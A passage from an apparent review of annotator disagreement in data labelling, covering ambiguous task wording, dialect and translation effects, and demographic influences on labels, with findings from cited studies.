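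Abstract words are harder to handle because annotators may not notice that they have chosen one of several possible meanings. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful". One annotator may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable (giving the user something to do).

Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "I failed my driving test again, and my next one is in two weeks." One reply explains how examiners mark the test, another says that failing twice is disheartening and that many people pass later, and a third sets out a practice plan for the fortnight. Annotators might choose different replies as the most helpful even if they all agree on which is most informative, which is most comforting and which gives the user most to do. They would then be answering different questions rather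 than disagreeing about the replies, though their choices could look like a difference in values, as if some cared about facts and others about kindness.

If annotators disagree because they value different things, it may be right to give different users different kinds of reply. But if they have read "helpful" in different ways, the developer needs to fix the question, since personalising the chatbot would mean treating a misunderstanding as a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues add that checking annotators' consistency can't expose this problem. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will consistently report a real preference, but about something the team did not mean to ask. Interviews about how annotators understood the word can reveal the problem, as can statistical tests of whether a question works the same way for different groups.

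Ghafouri and colleagues argue for the three readings as an example, but did not measure how many annotators adopt each one. Disagreement over what the question means is also harder to separate from disagreement over values than the example suggests. Even after a team defines the three qualities, annotators may weight them differently when judging a reply overall, which is a difference of values. A team can separate the two kinds of disagreement by asking about each quality before asking for an overall judgement. If annotators agree on the qualities but disagree on the overall judgement, different weighting becomes the more likely explanation.

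### Disagreement in apparently factual tasks

Tasks that don't involve taste or morality also need a list of causes. In sentence inference, for example, annotators read one sentence and decide whether a second follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. Given "The committee met in Paris", most people would say it follows that the committee met in France. A strict annotator might object that there is a Paris in Texas, and the instructions may not state whether "follows" means "certainly" or "very probably".

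Liu and Roth report that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argued that many of the disagreements in this task reflect real ambiguity in the language and variation between individuals rather than mistakes. They also report that Jiang and de Marneffe sorted the causes into uncertainty in the language, annotators' biases and the design of the task, and concluded that much of the apparent noise was systematic and predictable. These three groups roughly match Xu and Jurgens's data, annotator and task causes, even though the task sounds like an exercise in logic.

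Image labelling is no less prone to disagreement. In Parrish and colleagues' collection, which covers 23 labels, 38.5% of the 10,668 image-label pairs had no two-thirds majority for or against the label. Even for "pizza", annotators reached no such majority on 65 of 164 images. These rates, like the one for "bird", would be lower in an ordinary collection.

Some questions could not be answered from the photograph. A picture of a festive meal may not show whether the family is celebrating Thanksgiving, and raters reached no clear answer on 78 of the 94 images with that label. "Unable to tell" was the most common response for 2,039 combinations in the first round of labelling. Harvey and colleagues recommend offering this option because it helps distinguish an impossible item from an ambiguous instruction. It works best if annotators can also write down what is missing, since they may choose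 "unable to tell" when the question is vague as well as when the photograph is uninformative.

### Classifications for particular tasks

A team can't use general categories such as "subjectivity" to identify which of its items will cause trouble. Zhang, Wang and colleagues developed ten more specific categories for preference comparisons between chatbot replies by examining 100 split comparisons from each of their two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The table shows how often they assigned some of the more common causes, as a share of the split comparisons. A comparison could have more than one cause, so the shares do not add up to 100%.

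| Cause | Example of a prompt that divided annotators | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | Whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | A comparison of two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | A recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
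| Errors in a reply | A question about an algorithm in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Annotators also disagreed about whether a chatbot should refuse a request and which of two refusals was better. A team preparing a similar task can use these categories to look for items likely to cause disagreement, such as pairs in which one reply is several times longer than the other.

Xu and Jurgens report that Sandri and colleagues used four categories of disagreement for offensive language: sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, which was the main cause. Both this scheme and the chatbot scheme allow for mistakes and unclear material. But the chatbot scheme mostly describes features of the replies, while Sandri and colleagues' scheme describes what went wrong or differed when someone labelled a text. A team could use the chatbot scheme to decide which items to examine and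 the other to ask why people might disagree about them.

Even experts can struggle to name the cause of a disagreement. Three of the researchers on the chatbot study independently classified 50 new comparisons from each dataset, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.59 for one dataset and 0.58 for the other. The test was strict, since two researchers counted as agreeing on a comparison only if they chose exactly the same set of causes. Even so, these results are a good reason to have two people draft the list separately and then discuss the differences.

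The classifications also conflict in ways that affect what a team would do:

- Harvey and colleagues use "ambiguity" for a fault in the instructions, and Xu and Jurgens use it for language with several meanings. The first calls for better instructions. The second may be a property of the text that the team wants to record.
- When an item does not settle its own label, Harvey and colleagues suggest reprocessing or filtering the data. Researchers who regard several interpretations as legitimate would keep the item and all its labels.
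- "Identity" in Harvey and colleagues' scheme means that the wrong person answered. Xu and Jurgens use the word for personal and social differences that a model might need to represent.

Different schemes can also attribute the same disagreement to different causes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues treat the choice between a long and a short answer about necklaces as a matter of taste. But the HelpSteer2 annotators were scoring "overall helpfulness", so someone who read "helpful" as "informative" had a reason to prefer longer answers regardless of taste. Ghafouri and colleagues' account implies that some of what looks like taste may come from the wording of the question, though the published shares don't show how much.

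### From suspected causes to decisions

For each suspected cause of disagreement, the team should write down what would divide annotators, on which items, and in what pattern. The team then decides whether to capture, clarify or remove the difference. Capturing it means recruiting enough people to measure it and keeping their individual labels. Clarifying it means changing the question, categories or instructions so that the difference does not arise. Removing it means dropping the items, or not asking a question of people who can't answer it.

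The team can later check each entry against the pattern of labels it predicts. If annotators read a word in two ways, each person should stay with one reading, and labels should differ mainly on items where the readings lead to different answers. Accidental errors should be scattered, including over easy items. An item that can't be answered should get many "unable to tell" responses or guesses. A consistent difference of opinion can produce the same pattern as a consistent difference in reading, so the team also needs to ask some annotators for their reasons.

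Some evidence suggests that clarifying instructions helps. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) compared clear rules with vaguer standards in an image-labelling task. On one group of images, rules raised average accuracy from 60% to 76%. They made little difference on images that annotators mostly labelled correctly anyway. Accuracy can only be measured when there is a right answer, so this result doesn't support writing rules about matters of taste.

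*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a contest that needed images with indisputable labels. People labelled each image as a bird, a bicycle or ambiguous, and the organisers removed every image that did not receive a unanimous "bird" or "bicycle". This suited the contest, but a developer who tested a wildlife camera on the remaining images would not learn how it handled a bird half hidden by leaves.

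Suppose a team is building a chatbot to advise tenants, and wants its replies to tell people what to do next. It plans to show annotators a tenant's message with a reply and ask, "Is this reply helpful?" Its list might look like this:

| What would divide annotators | On which items | Expected pattern | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" may mean informative, supportive or actionable | Replies that explain the law or offer sympathy but suggest no next step | Each annotator keeps to one reading | Clarify: ask "Does this reply tell the tenant what to do next?" |
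| People want different amounts of detail | Long and short replies that recommend the same steps | The same people keep preferring the short ones | Capture: ask about length separately and store every answer |
| The law depends on where the tenant lives, and the message doesn't say | Questions about deposits and eviction notices | Many "unable to tell" answers, or annotators assume their own region | Remove: drop the message, unless the team can add the location |
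| Most annotators can't spot a legal mistake | Confident replies that give a wrong deadline | Housing lawyers object and other annotators approve | Remove: put questions of legal accuracy to lawyers only |
| Annotators have no view to report | Greetings and other routine exchanges | The same person answers differently on different occasions | Remove: leave these exchanges out |

The last row covers a cause that is not among Harvey and colleagues' five. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They call such answers non-attitudes, which are responses from people who have no real preference but must enter something. Asking the question more clearly would not help much, because these annotators have no real preference to report.

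The team should also clarify "helpful" before measuring the difference it wants to capture. Otherwise, it can't tell whether annotators chose the short reply because they like brevity or because they think it is more practical. These decisions would change with a different purpose. A researcher studying what tenants mean by "helpful" would leave the word undefined, ask annotators to explain it, and capture the differences in interpretation that the chatbot team removes from its question.

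### What a list made in advance will miss

Nedoluzhko and colleagues show how well experienced people can predict disagreement. They drew on years of work with Czech texts to design two collections around the causes of disagreement they expected, then gathered the labels and compared them with those expectations.

In the first collection, three annotators identified what a highlighted expression referred to in each of 1,024 passages. The team had run five language-processing models on the passages beforehand, expecting people to struggle where the models gave different answers. As expected, all three annotators agreed less often on those passages (39%) than on passages where all five models gave the same answer (66%). A labelling team could use this method to find items worth discussing, although an item can still be difficult when the models' answers match.

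References to things in general, such as cars as a type, caused hardly any more disagreement than references to a particular car, so another of the team's predictions failed. Annotators fully agreed on 45% of the general references and 48% of the particular ones.

In the second collection, five annotators looked at 512 pairs of sentences joined by a word such as "however" and chose which part of the first sentence the second one responded to. The team expected reported speech to cause confusion. If one sentence reports what a politician emphasised and the next begins with "however", a reader may not know whether the politician is still speaking. Reported speech did not affect agreement, but the complexity of the first sentence did. All five annotators agreed on 48% of the pairs with two possible answers, but on only 27% of those with three or more. Some drop is unsurprising, since more options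 give people more ways to differ.

These were specialists studying their own language, and two of their main predictions were still wrong. A team working on an unfamiliar subject should expect to do worse, and should leave room in its list for causes that annotators report. Nedoluzhko and colleagues required a written explanation for every label, and these showed patterns that no list of causes would have contained. Some annotators who chose the same answer had seriously considered another, while others reasoned in almost the same way and then chose differently.

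## Language and dialect differences

Many labelling projects give annotators text in a dialect they don't speak, or instructions in a language they read poorly. If an annotator labels a post differently from others because they misread it, the team should have someone who speaks the dialect relabel it. If the annotator understood the post and judged it differently, a team that wants to record a range of views should keep the label.

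### Dialect words that outsiders misread

African American English is a set of varieties of US English common among Black Americans, though not limited to them. In these varieties, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective, a toxicity detector trained on crowdworkers' labels, gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

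The researchers found a similar pattern in two widely used collections of labelled tweets. The more a tweet's vocabulary resembled African American English, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in one collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the other (0.35). A classifier they trained on the first collection wrongly marked 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English more typical of white Americans. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found racial bias of this kind in classifiers trained on each of the five datasets they tested.

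The tweets in each dialect might differ in content, so these correlations don't prove that annotators misread anything. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk with 1,351 tweets, collecting five labels per tweet in each of three conditions. One group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw the tweet's likely dialect, with a note that dialect can hint at the author's race. A third was encouraged to consider the author's likely race. The table shows the average answers for tweets in African American English, where "no" counts as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1.

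| Question | Tweet only | Likely dialect | Likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this offend anyone? | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Does this offend you? | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

All the reductions were statistically significant except the one from 0.33 to 0.30. Naming the dialect changed what annotators thought about other people's reactions, but its effect on their own reactions was too small to distinguish from chance. It is hard to know whether this helped them understand the tweets, because the name of a dialect doesn't explain its words. Sap and colleagues also point out that people may have answered differently to avoid seeming prejudiced, and that 75% of the workers were white.

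Some annotators may understand the dialect but dislike it. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. The link was weak, with a correlation of only 0.089 between scores on the scale and ratings of such posts as racist. Explaining the words would not help much where prejudice is the cause. Recruiting people who understand the dialect won't necessarily exclude prejudiced judgements, so a team that wants to exclude them has to say so in its bounds of acceptable disagreement.

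### Arabic dialects, with and without matched annotators

Most Arabic speakers can follow Modern Standard Arabic, the form used in schools and newspapers, but speakers of one regional dialect can't always understand another. Labelling teams often assign texts to Arabic speakers at random anyway. In *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*, Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater (2024) examined 15 datasets labelled this way. They used a model to score each text from 0 (standard Arabic) to 1 (strongly dialectal), sorted the texts into ten bands, and calculated how often all the annotators agreed in each band.

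In eight of the twelve datasets for tasks such as detecting sarcasm or hate speech, agreement fell as texts became more dialectal. The decline was most consistent for texts that most annotators had labelled inoffensive, neutral or not sarcastic. Keleg and colleagues suggest that annotators have to understand a whole text to rule out an insult, whereas a single familiar word can be enough to spot one. For example, all three annotators labelled as hate speech a strongly dialectal comment that contained the standard Arabic for "you insect". They may have recognised those words without following the rest, so agreement doesn't prove that annotators understood a text.

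Keleg and colleagues didn't know which dialects the annotators spoke, so they couldn't show directly that annotators unfamiliar with a dialect caused the disagreement. However, they cite two studies that compared how annotators labelled their own dialect and other dialects. Annotators identified sarcasm more accurately in their own dialect, which suggests they understood it better. They were also more lenient about hate speech in their own dialect, which could reflect either better understanding or a different judgement.

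For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and had three native speakers of each dialect label every comment in that dialect as sexist or not sexist. Each annotator was born in the relevant country, still lived there and was a citizen. An early trial had required only residence, and some participants' labels differed markedly from everyone else's.

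Annotators who shared a dialect still disagreed on 34.1% of the comments, and their overall kappa was 0.53. A majority vote would hide this disagreement. About 43% of the comments that the majority labelled sexist had one annotator who disagreed. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers mixed in 450 clear cases and every annotator labelled at least 95% of them correctly. When annotators saw 96 comments again in later batches, they repeated their earlier answers 93.4% of the time on average. One Moroccan annotator labelled 33% of the comments sexist and another labelled 55%, so they probably had different thresholds for calling a comment sexist.

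If annotators had struggled to understand the comments, they should have disagreed more often about strongly dialectal ones, as annotators did in most of Keleg and colleagues' datasets. Bazaid and Zubiaga found almost no relationship between how dialectal a comment was and how much annotators disagreed about it, within any dialect (correlations from −0.03 to 0.09). They checked only the 20% of comments they had set aside for testing models. The two studies also used different texts and tasks, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that matching annotators to dialects can remove much of the disagreement that comes from not understanding a dialect, while leaving real differences of judgement in place.

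Bazaid and Zubiaga then tested AI models against the majority labels. GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model, and two Arabic models trained on those labels differed from the majority label on 30–45% of the comments that had divided annotators and 9–23% of the unanimous ones. A third of the human labels on divided comments also differed from the majority, so much of the measured error reflects disagreement between people.

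Errors are harder to excuse on comments where all the annotators agreed. GPT-5.6 Terra labelled an Egyptian comment sexist for describing the hijab as a religious obligation, though all three annotators labelled it "not sexist". It repeatedly made similar mistakes with religious advice about modesty, even though its prompt contained the annotators' definition of sexism.

The 34.1% figure is probably higher than it would be for ordinary YouTube comments, because the videos covered subjects such as marriage and harassment and the researchers added comments that a model had flagged as sexist. Each dialect had its own annotators and comments, so the study can't show whether Egyptians and Moroccans would judge the same comment differently. Bazaid and Zubiaga plan to test this by having annotators label some comments from the other two dialects.

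### Category names that don't translate exactly

An annotator can understand an image and still choose the wrong category, because a translated category name may cover a different set of objects. For example, the Spanish word *reloj* covers both clocks and watches. If a team translates the category "watch" as *reloj*, Spanish-speaking annotators will reasonably apply it to wall clocks. They will agree with English-speaking annotators about wristwatches but disagree about wall clocks, however carefully both groups work.

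In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) describe a similar problem among Venezuelan image labellers. They conducted 55 interviews, mostly with people doing data work for three online platforms in Venezuela and a company in Argentina, and analysed 210 instruction documents. One labeller, Yolima, said most of her mistakes involved parts of the bathroom. She believed the categories came from the United States, and she didn't know what the people who wrote them would call a shower or a *lavadero*, a sink with a washboard common in Latin American homes. Some things she considered a shower belonged to a different category on the platform. Fleisig and colleagues put "errors" in quotation marks when they discuss this case, since the labeller's answer was reasonable in her own language.

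Some category names in the instructions that Miceli and Posada examined assumed a particular viewpoint. "Foreign language" meant any language except English, and the examples of a "mail truck" showed only US Postal Service vehicles. A Spanish speaker could easily label an English sentence "foreign language" and treat a Spanish one as normal.

Most of the workers had limited English, but two of the platforms gave instructions only in English and the third used automatic translations that contained errors. Workers relied on Google Translate or on Spanish guides that other workers had written. These guides explained the categories and gave advice on avoiding a ban. A team using such platforms can't be sure what instructions its annotators are following, and the disagreement it measures may come from differences between unofficial guides. The interviews establish that these problems occur, but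 they don't measure how many labels were affected.

### Regional names for the same thing

People who share a language can also use different names for the same object. "Chips" are hot fried potatoes in Britain and a cold snack from a packet in the United States, so annotators from the two countries might label the same photograph differently. At the Argentine company that Miceli and Posada studied, a client asked annotators to invent names for vehicles in "neutral Spanish", without local expressions. Workers and managers repeatedly debated which names the client would consider neutral.

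There is less evidence that regional names cause much disagreement. Fleisig and colleagues cite the image contest described earlier, in which Parrish and colleagues collected ratings from the United States, India and Canada. For one image, 92% of American raters accepted the label "bird" and 86% of Indian raters were unsure. Parrish and colleagues mention regional names as a possible source of disagreement, but they didn't test this separately. Regional names also seem unlikely to explain the disagreement over this image, because "bird" is not a regional word.

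The overall results don't point to strong national differences either. In the contest's first rating task, 41 people provided 19 ratings for each pair of image and label. On measures that correct for chance, American raters agreed with Indian raters (0.54) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.53). Canadian raters agreed less with each other (0.38) than with either of the other groups. Adding a rater's country to a statistical model of the ratings improved a standard measure of fit by 35 points, far less than the 7,642-point improvement from adding the label being judged.

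*Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) tested regional differences more directly, using Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs labelled by the residents. The researchers asked 79 people from six countries whether they agreed with labels that earlier annotators had disputed. Across 12,507 answers, people from the region where a photograph was taken disagreed about as much as people from elsewhere.

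A team can settle most regional naming problems by putting a picture or short definition beside each category name, so it probably doesn't need to recruit separate national groups just to resolve them.

### Judging text in a second language

People may react differently to a text in their second language even when they understand every word. Earlier research found that bilingual people find swear words less forceful in their second language, and that people's moral positions can depend on the language they use. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) therefore expected annotators to change their labels more often when the language of a text changed.

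The study recruited 30 native German speakers who were fluent in English. They labelled 96 texts as hateful or not hateful, half in each language, and did so again at least two weeks later. In the second round, half of the texts appeared in the other language. The analysis covered the 22 people who finished both rounds and answered every attention check correctly.

The annotators gave the same answer 72.3% of the time when the language stayed the same and 76.9% when it changed, the opposite of what Abercrombie and colleagues expected. The researchers suspect that 96 texts were too few to separate an effect of language from other influences. All the annotators were fluent in English, so the result doesn't apply to people like the Venezuelan workers, who struggled to read their instructions.

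Translation may have affected the labels more than fluency did. Agreement between annotators was slightly lower for the German texts than for the English ones (kappa of 0.27 and 0.29), even though German was their first language. Their majority labels matched those in the original English dataset for 74.0% of the English texts and 68.9% of the German ones. Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that translation made some texts more ambiguous, even though experts had translated them carefully to preserve the level of abuse. A team that translates a labelled dataset should therefore have annotators relabel at least a sample of the translated texts.

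The annotators in this experiment changed more than a quarter of their answers even when they reread the same text in the same language, so a few changed labels after a switch of language are weak evidence of a second-language effect. A team could instead compare how often people choose "hateful" in each language. Random changes should roughly cancel out, but if people react less strongly in their second language, they should choose "hateful" less often in it.

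### Telling misunderstanding from a difference of judgement

The simplest way to test whether annotators understand a dialect is to ask them what a post means before they label it. If an annotator writes that "I saw his ass yesterday" means the speaker saw a man undressed, the team knows that the label is based on a misreading. This takes time, so it makes sense to ask only about a sample of posts, especially those on which speakers of the dialect disagree with everyone else.

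Confidence ratings are quicker to collect but harder to interpret. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), annotators rated their confidence in their own labels from 1 to 5. One who had worked without detailed criteria chose 2, explaining that much of the African American English was hard to understand accurately. Another, who had received five hours of training, chose 4 and wrote that the dialect was "not really an issue", because a phrase counted as aggressive if some people saw it that way, even if others used it differently. On that reading of the criteria, an annotator can be confident without knowing what the phrase means to the people who use it. Confidence ratings also don't identify annotators who misread a post without realising it.

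A team can better tell whether unfamiliar language caused a disagreement by explaining the unfamiliar words and asking for a new label. If an annotator changes "offensive" to "not offensive" after reading the explanation, the first label probably came from a misunderstanding. If the label stays the same, the annotator probably has a different opinion of the post. Since people also change their answers for no clear reason, a second group should relabel the same posts without an explanation. The difference in how often the two groups change their labels shows how much effect the explanation had.

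Clear cases written in the dialect, like those Bazaid and Zubiaga used, can identify annotators who can't read it at all. These cases are less useful for testing whether annotators understand borderline posts, where the meaning may depend on one unfamiliar word.

### Questions to settle before labelling

The team first needs to know which dialects and languages occur in its data. For *NADI 2024* (2024), a shared research task on identifying Arabic dialects, three native speakers from each of ten countries read all 1,120 tweets and judged whether each was valid in one of their country's dialects. A tweet could therefore belong to several dialects, which is more realistic than assigning it only one. A smaller team can add the question "Is this written in your dialect?" to the labelling task. Bazaid and Zubiaga did this and removed 739 comments that fewer than two of the three annotators recognised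 as their own dialect.

The team should then ask annotators which dialects they grew up with and which they use now. Bazaid and Zubiaga's early trial suggests that language or country of residence is a poor substitute for this information. The answers need only as much detail as the task requires. Annotators may need only the standard language to label formal news reports, but they need to know a local forum's slang to label its jokes.

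The instructions should be in a language that annotators read comfortably. For *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020), native speakers translated the English instructions and a second native speaker checked each translation. The researchers used quiz questions to test whether annotators had understood the instructions. They also disabled Chrome's translation tool for non-English tasks, which made it harder for people who couldn't read the language to take part.

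A fluent translation of the instructions can still contain a category name that covers different objects from the original. To check for this, the team can ask a few speakers of each language to sort some borderline pictures using the category names in their own language, then compare the results. For example, Spanish speakers would put a picture of a wall clock under *reloj*, but English speakers would not put it under "watch".

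Finally, the team has to decide which items need a speaker of a particular dialect. Keleg and colleagues recommend sending strongly dialectal texts to native speakers and letting any Arabic speaker label texts close to the standard language. In six of their 15 datasets, more than half of the texts scored below 0.1 for dialect, so this would save a lot of specialist time. Software also tends to identify the dialect of a text more accurately when the text contains many dialect features, so the texts that most need matching should be the easiest to match. A plan for a project on offensive comments might look like this:

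| Comment | Who labels it |
|---|---|
| In the standard language | Any annotator who reads it well |
| Mostly standard, with a few dialect words | Any annotator, with an explanation of those words |
| Strongly dialectal | Native speakers of that dialect |
| Possibly in either of two dialects | Speakers of both, who first say whether they understand it |
| Part of a shared sample from every dialect | Speakers of every dialect, with explanations where needed |

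The shared sample lets the team compare how the groups judge the same comments, which Bazaid and Zubiaga could not do.

Matching annotators to the dialect of the text is also wrong for some purposes. A company that wants to know whether an advertisement written in dialect will offend the general public needs labels from people who don't speak the dialect, and it shouldn't explain the words to them. Some will misread the advertisement, but so will some of the public, so their misreadings belong in the data.

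## Social and cultural differences

Annotators who understand a text equally well may still judge it differently because of their age, politics, nationality or past experience. A team could ask about dozens of such factors, but each question takes time and many of the answers are private. The team therefore needs to know which factors predict annotators' labels well enough to be worth asking about.

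Most research on social and cultural differences among annotators concerns offensive or hateful language in English. Several studies also reuse the same data, especially a collection by Kumar and colleagues in which more than 17,000 people in the United States rated the toxicity of online comments. The evidence is therefore narrower than one might expect from the number of papers.

### Evidence for and against group differences

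In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) asked 262 people, chosen to match the US population in age, sex and race, to rate the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. Compared with Asian annotators rating the same comments, Black annotators gave ratings 0.18 points higher, and Hispanic or Latino annotators gave ratings 0.41 points lower. People aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher than the youngest group, and non-binary people gave ratings 0.23 points lower than men. Ratings did not differ significantly between men and women, or between education levels.

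Education did matter in a second task, in which another 459 people highlighted the answer to a question in a short passage. On an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, people with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than people whose education ended with high school.

The evidence on gender also varies by task. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Wojatzki and colleagues that linked gender to hate speech labels. They also cite Biester and colleagues, who found that demographic attributes did not consistently explain labels for less socially charged tasks, such as judging how similar two words are.

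*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) analyses about 3,000 labelling assignments for posts about US elections. Annotators' political affiliation predicted whether they labelled a post "conspiracy", but only weakly (0.07 on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). Republicans applied the "hate speech" label more than other groups did, while use of the "satire" label showed no notable political differences.

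Annotators' politics can also be associated with higher ratings on some items and lower ratings on others. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, more conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic, but more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A study that averaged over both kinds of post might find little political difference, because the two patterns would partly cancel out.

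### How much these characteristics explain

A real difference can be too small to be useful. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) calculated the share of variation in ratings that annotators' characteristics could explain in ten labelling tasks. A share of 0% would mean that the characteristics didn't help predict ratings, and 100% that they determined ratings completely. The table shows some of the results, with voting for comparison.

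| Judgement | What the researchers knew about each person | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness of emails | Demographics | 1.4% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | Demographics | 2.9% |
| Sentiment of tweets | Demographics and attitudes | 3.6% |
| Irony in social media posts | Demographics | 9.1% |
| Toxicity of online comments (Kumar and colleagues' data) | Demographics, attitudes and online behaviour | 10.6% |
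| Vote in the 2012 US presidential election | Demographics, attitudes and behaviour | 71.9% |

The comparison with voting is a little unfair, since all the voters answered one question while the annotators rated many different texts. But even if we leave out differences between texts, annotators' characteristics explain at most about 15% of the remaining variation in any of the ten tasks.

These figures cover whole datasets, so a characteristic with a small overall effect could still matter a great deal for a few items. Hu and Collier also assumed in their model that each characteristic had the same effect on every text, and they did not include combinations of characteristics.

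### Why a group difference can disappear

People in the same group differ in how readily they call something offensive. Suppose a study includes four annotators over 65 who each rate 50 comments, and one finds almost everything offensive. An analysis that treats the 200 ratings as independent will count that person's habit 50 times and may report it as an effect of age. Four people are also too few to tell us much about others over 65.

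Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, used a method that avoids this mistake. Their regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each factor contributes to a rating, has roughly this form:

rating = overall average + annotator's usual level + item's usual level + effects of characteristics and wording + unexplained remainder

An annotator who typically rates comments half a point above everyone else has a usual level of +0.5, and a comment that most people find offensive has a high level. Given these levels, a group difference counts only if it is larger than ordinary variation between individuals could easily produce.

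Pei and Jurgens's analysis of the offensiveness ratings allowed for differences between comments but not between annotators. Maurer and colleagues repeated the analysis with and without allowing for differences between annotators. The number after each ± is the standard error, a measure of how far chance might have shifted the estimate.

| Comparison | Without annotators' usual levels | With annotators' usual levels |
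|---|---|---|
| Black and Asian annotators | 0.18 ± 0.04 | 0.19 ± 0.16 |
| Hispanic or Latino and Asian annotators | −0.41 ± 0.08 | −0.40 ± 0.28 |
| Ages 60–64 and over 65 | 0.20 ± 0.05 | 0.19 ± 0.18 |
| Non-binary people and men | −0.23 ± 0.06 | −0.23 ± 0.21 |

All four differences were statistically significant in the first analysis and none were in the second. The estimates barely changed, but the standard errors grew to about 3.6 times their original size. For comparing groups, the 13,036 ratings therefore carried about as much information as 1,000 ratings each given by a different person. Race and age may still make a difference, but a study of 262 people can't distinguish differences of this size from the personal habits of whoever took part. The same doubt applies to the result on education and reading, because Pei and Jurgens did not allow for individual differences there either.

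### Characteristics that matter for particular items

Maurer and colleagues' main analysis covered four datasets of harmful language, in which more than 8,000 annotators made over 205,000 annotations of more than 25,000 items. They considered up to 19 facts about each annotator and over 300 measures of wording, such as the number of hateful words or personal names in a text. They also tested interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, hateful words might raise older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'.

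Testing hundreds of possible effects at once will make some look important by chance. The researchers therefore set their model to pull weak or uncertain effects towards zero and counted only those that remained clearly different from zero.

The first two datasets were Pei and Jurgens's offensiveness ratings and a collection of hate speech ratings by 1,385 people. In neither did any annotator characteristic matter by itself. Most of the effects that remained concerned wording alone (5 of 7 in the first dataset and 11 of 15 in the second), and the others were interactions:

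- Hateful words made little difference to the youngest annotators' offensiveness ratings, but made more difference the older the annotators were.
- In the hate speech data, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. A team that looked only at age would have missed this.
- Hindu annotators appeared to react differently to texts full of slang, misspellings or foreign scripts. The researchers traced this to an accident of which annotators had received which texts.

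The third dataset, D3CODE, contains ratings that 4,309 people in 21 countries gave to English comments. Maurer and colleagues randomly divided the annotators into two halves with a similar mix of backgrounds and analysed each half separately. About half of the effects appeared in both. Only one characteristic, how much annotators valued protecting others from harm, had an effect by itself in both halves. Around 40% of the effects were interactions between a characteristic and particular kinds of words. For example, women may give higher ratings than men to comments containing slurs related to prostitution.

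A team therefore can't assume that a pattern from one group of annotators will recur in the next, even if the groups appear similar. The failure rate may be somewhat exaggerated, though, because an effect that barely met the threshold in one half could have fallen just short in the other.

Maurer and colleagues analysed three samples from the fourth dataset, by Kumar and colleagues. Each sample had different comments and annotators. Only two characteristics mattered on their own in all three: whether annotators were fine with seeing the particular comment and whether they wanted it removed.

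These attitudes were the steadiest predictors, which is unsurprising because they are very close to the label. Someone who wants a comment removed will usually call it toxic. The answers can help explain a label, for instance by identifying people who find a comment toxic but would still allow it. However, a team can't use them to decide whom to recruit, because people can answer only after reading the comment.

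The method is also strict, so it probably missed some small effects, especially in the samples from Kumar and colleagues' data. But its results fit the earlier political example, in which conservative annotators were harsher than others on one kind of post and more lenient on another.

### From a group average to an individual

Even a well-established difference between groups is a weak basis for predicting how any one member will label. Suppose 30% of annotators over 60 call a comment offensive, compared with 20% of younger annotators. The older annotators are 50% more likely to object, but a prediction that a particular 65-year-old will object would still be wrong 70% of the time. Inferring individual behaviour from group behaviour is called the ecological fallacy.

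Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether group membership helps to predict individuals' labels. They trained a model on toxicity labels from 5,002 of Kumar and colleagues' annotators, with a component for each annotator and another for each group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34. They then randomly shuffled the annotators between groups and trained the model again. Using the real groups did not significantly improve predictions for gender, age, education or sexual orientation. For women, the model scored 62.3 out of 100 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones.

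That test made it hard for demographic data to improve predictions, because the model had already learned from at least some of each person's own labels. A team planning a project has no such labels. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) came closer to that team's situation by testing predictions for people whose labels were not in the training data. They combined five datasets, in which 2,614 people in the United States had judged intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment or the safety of chatbot conversations. They then trained a language model to predict each person's label from the text, with or without the person's age, gender, race and education.

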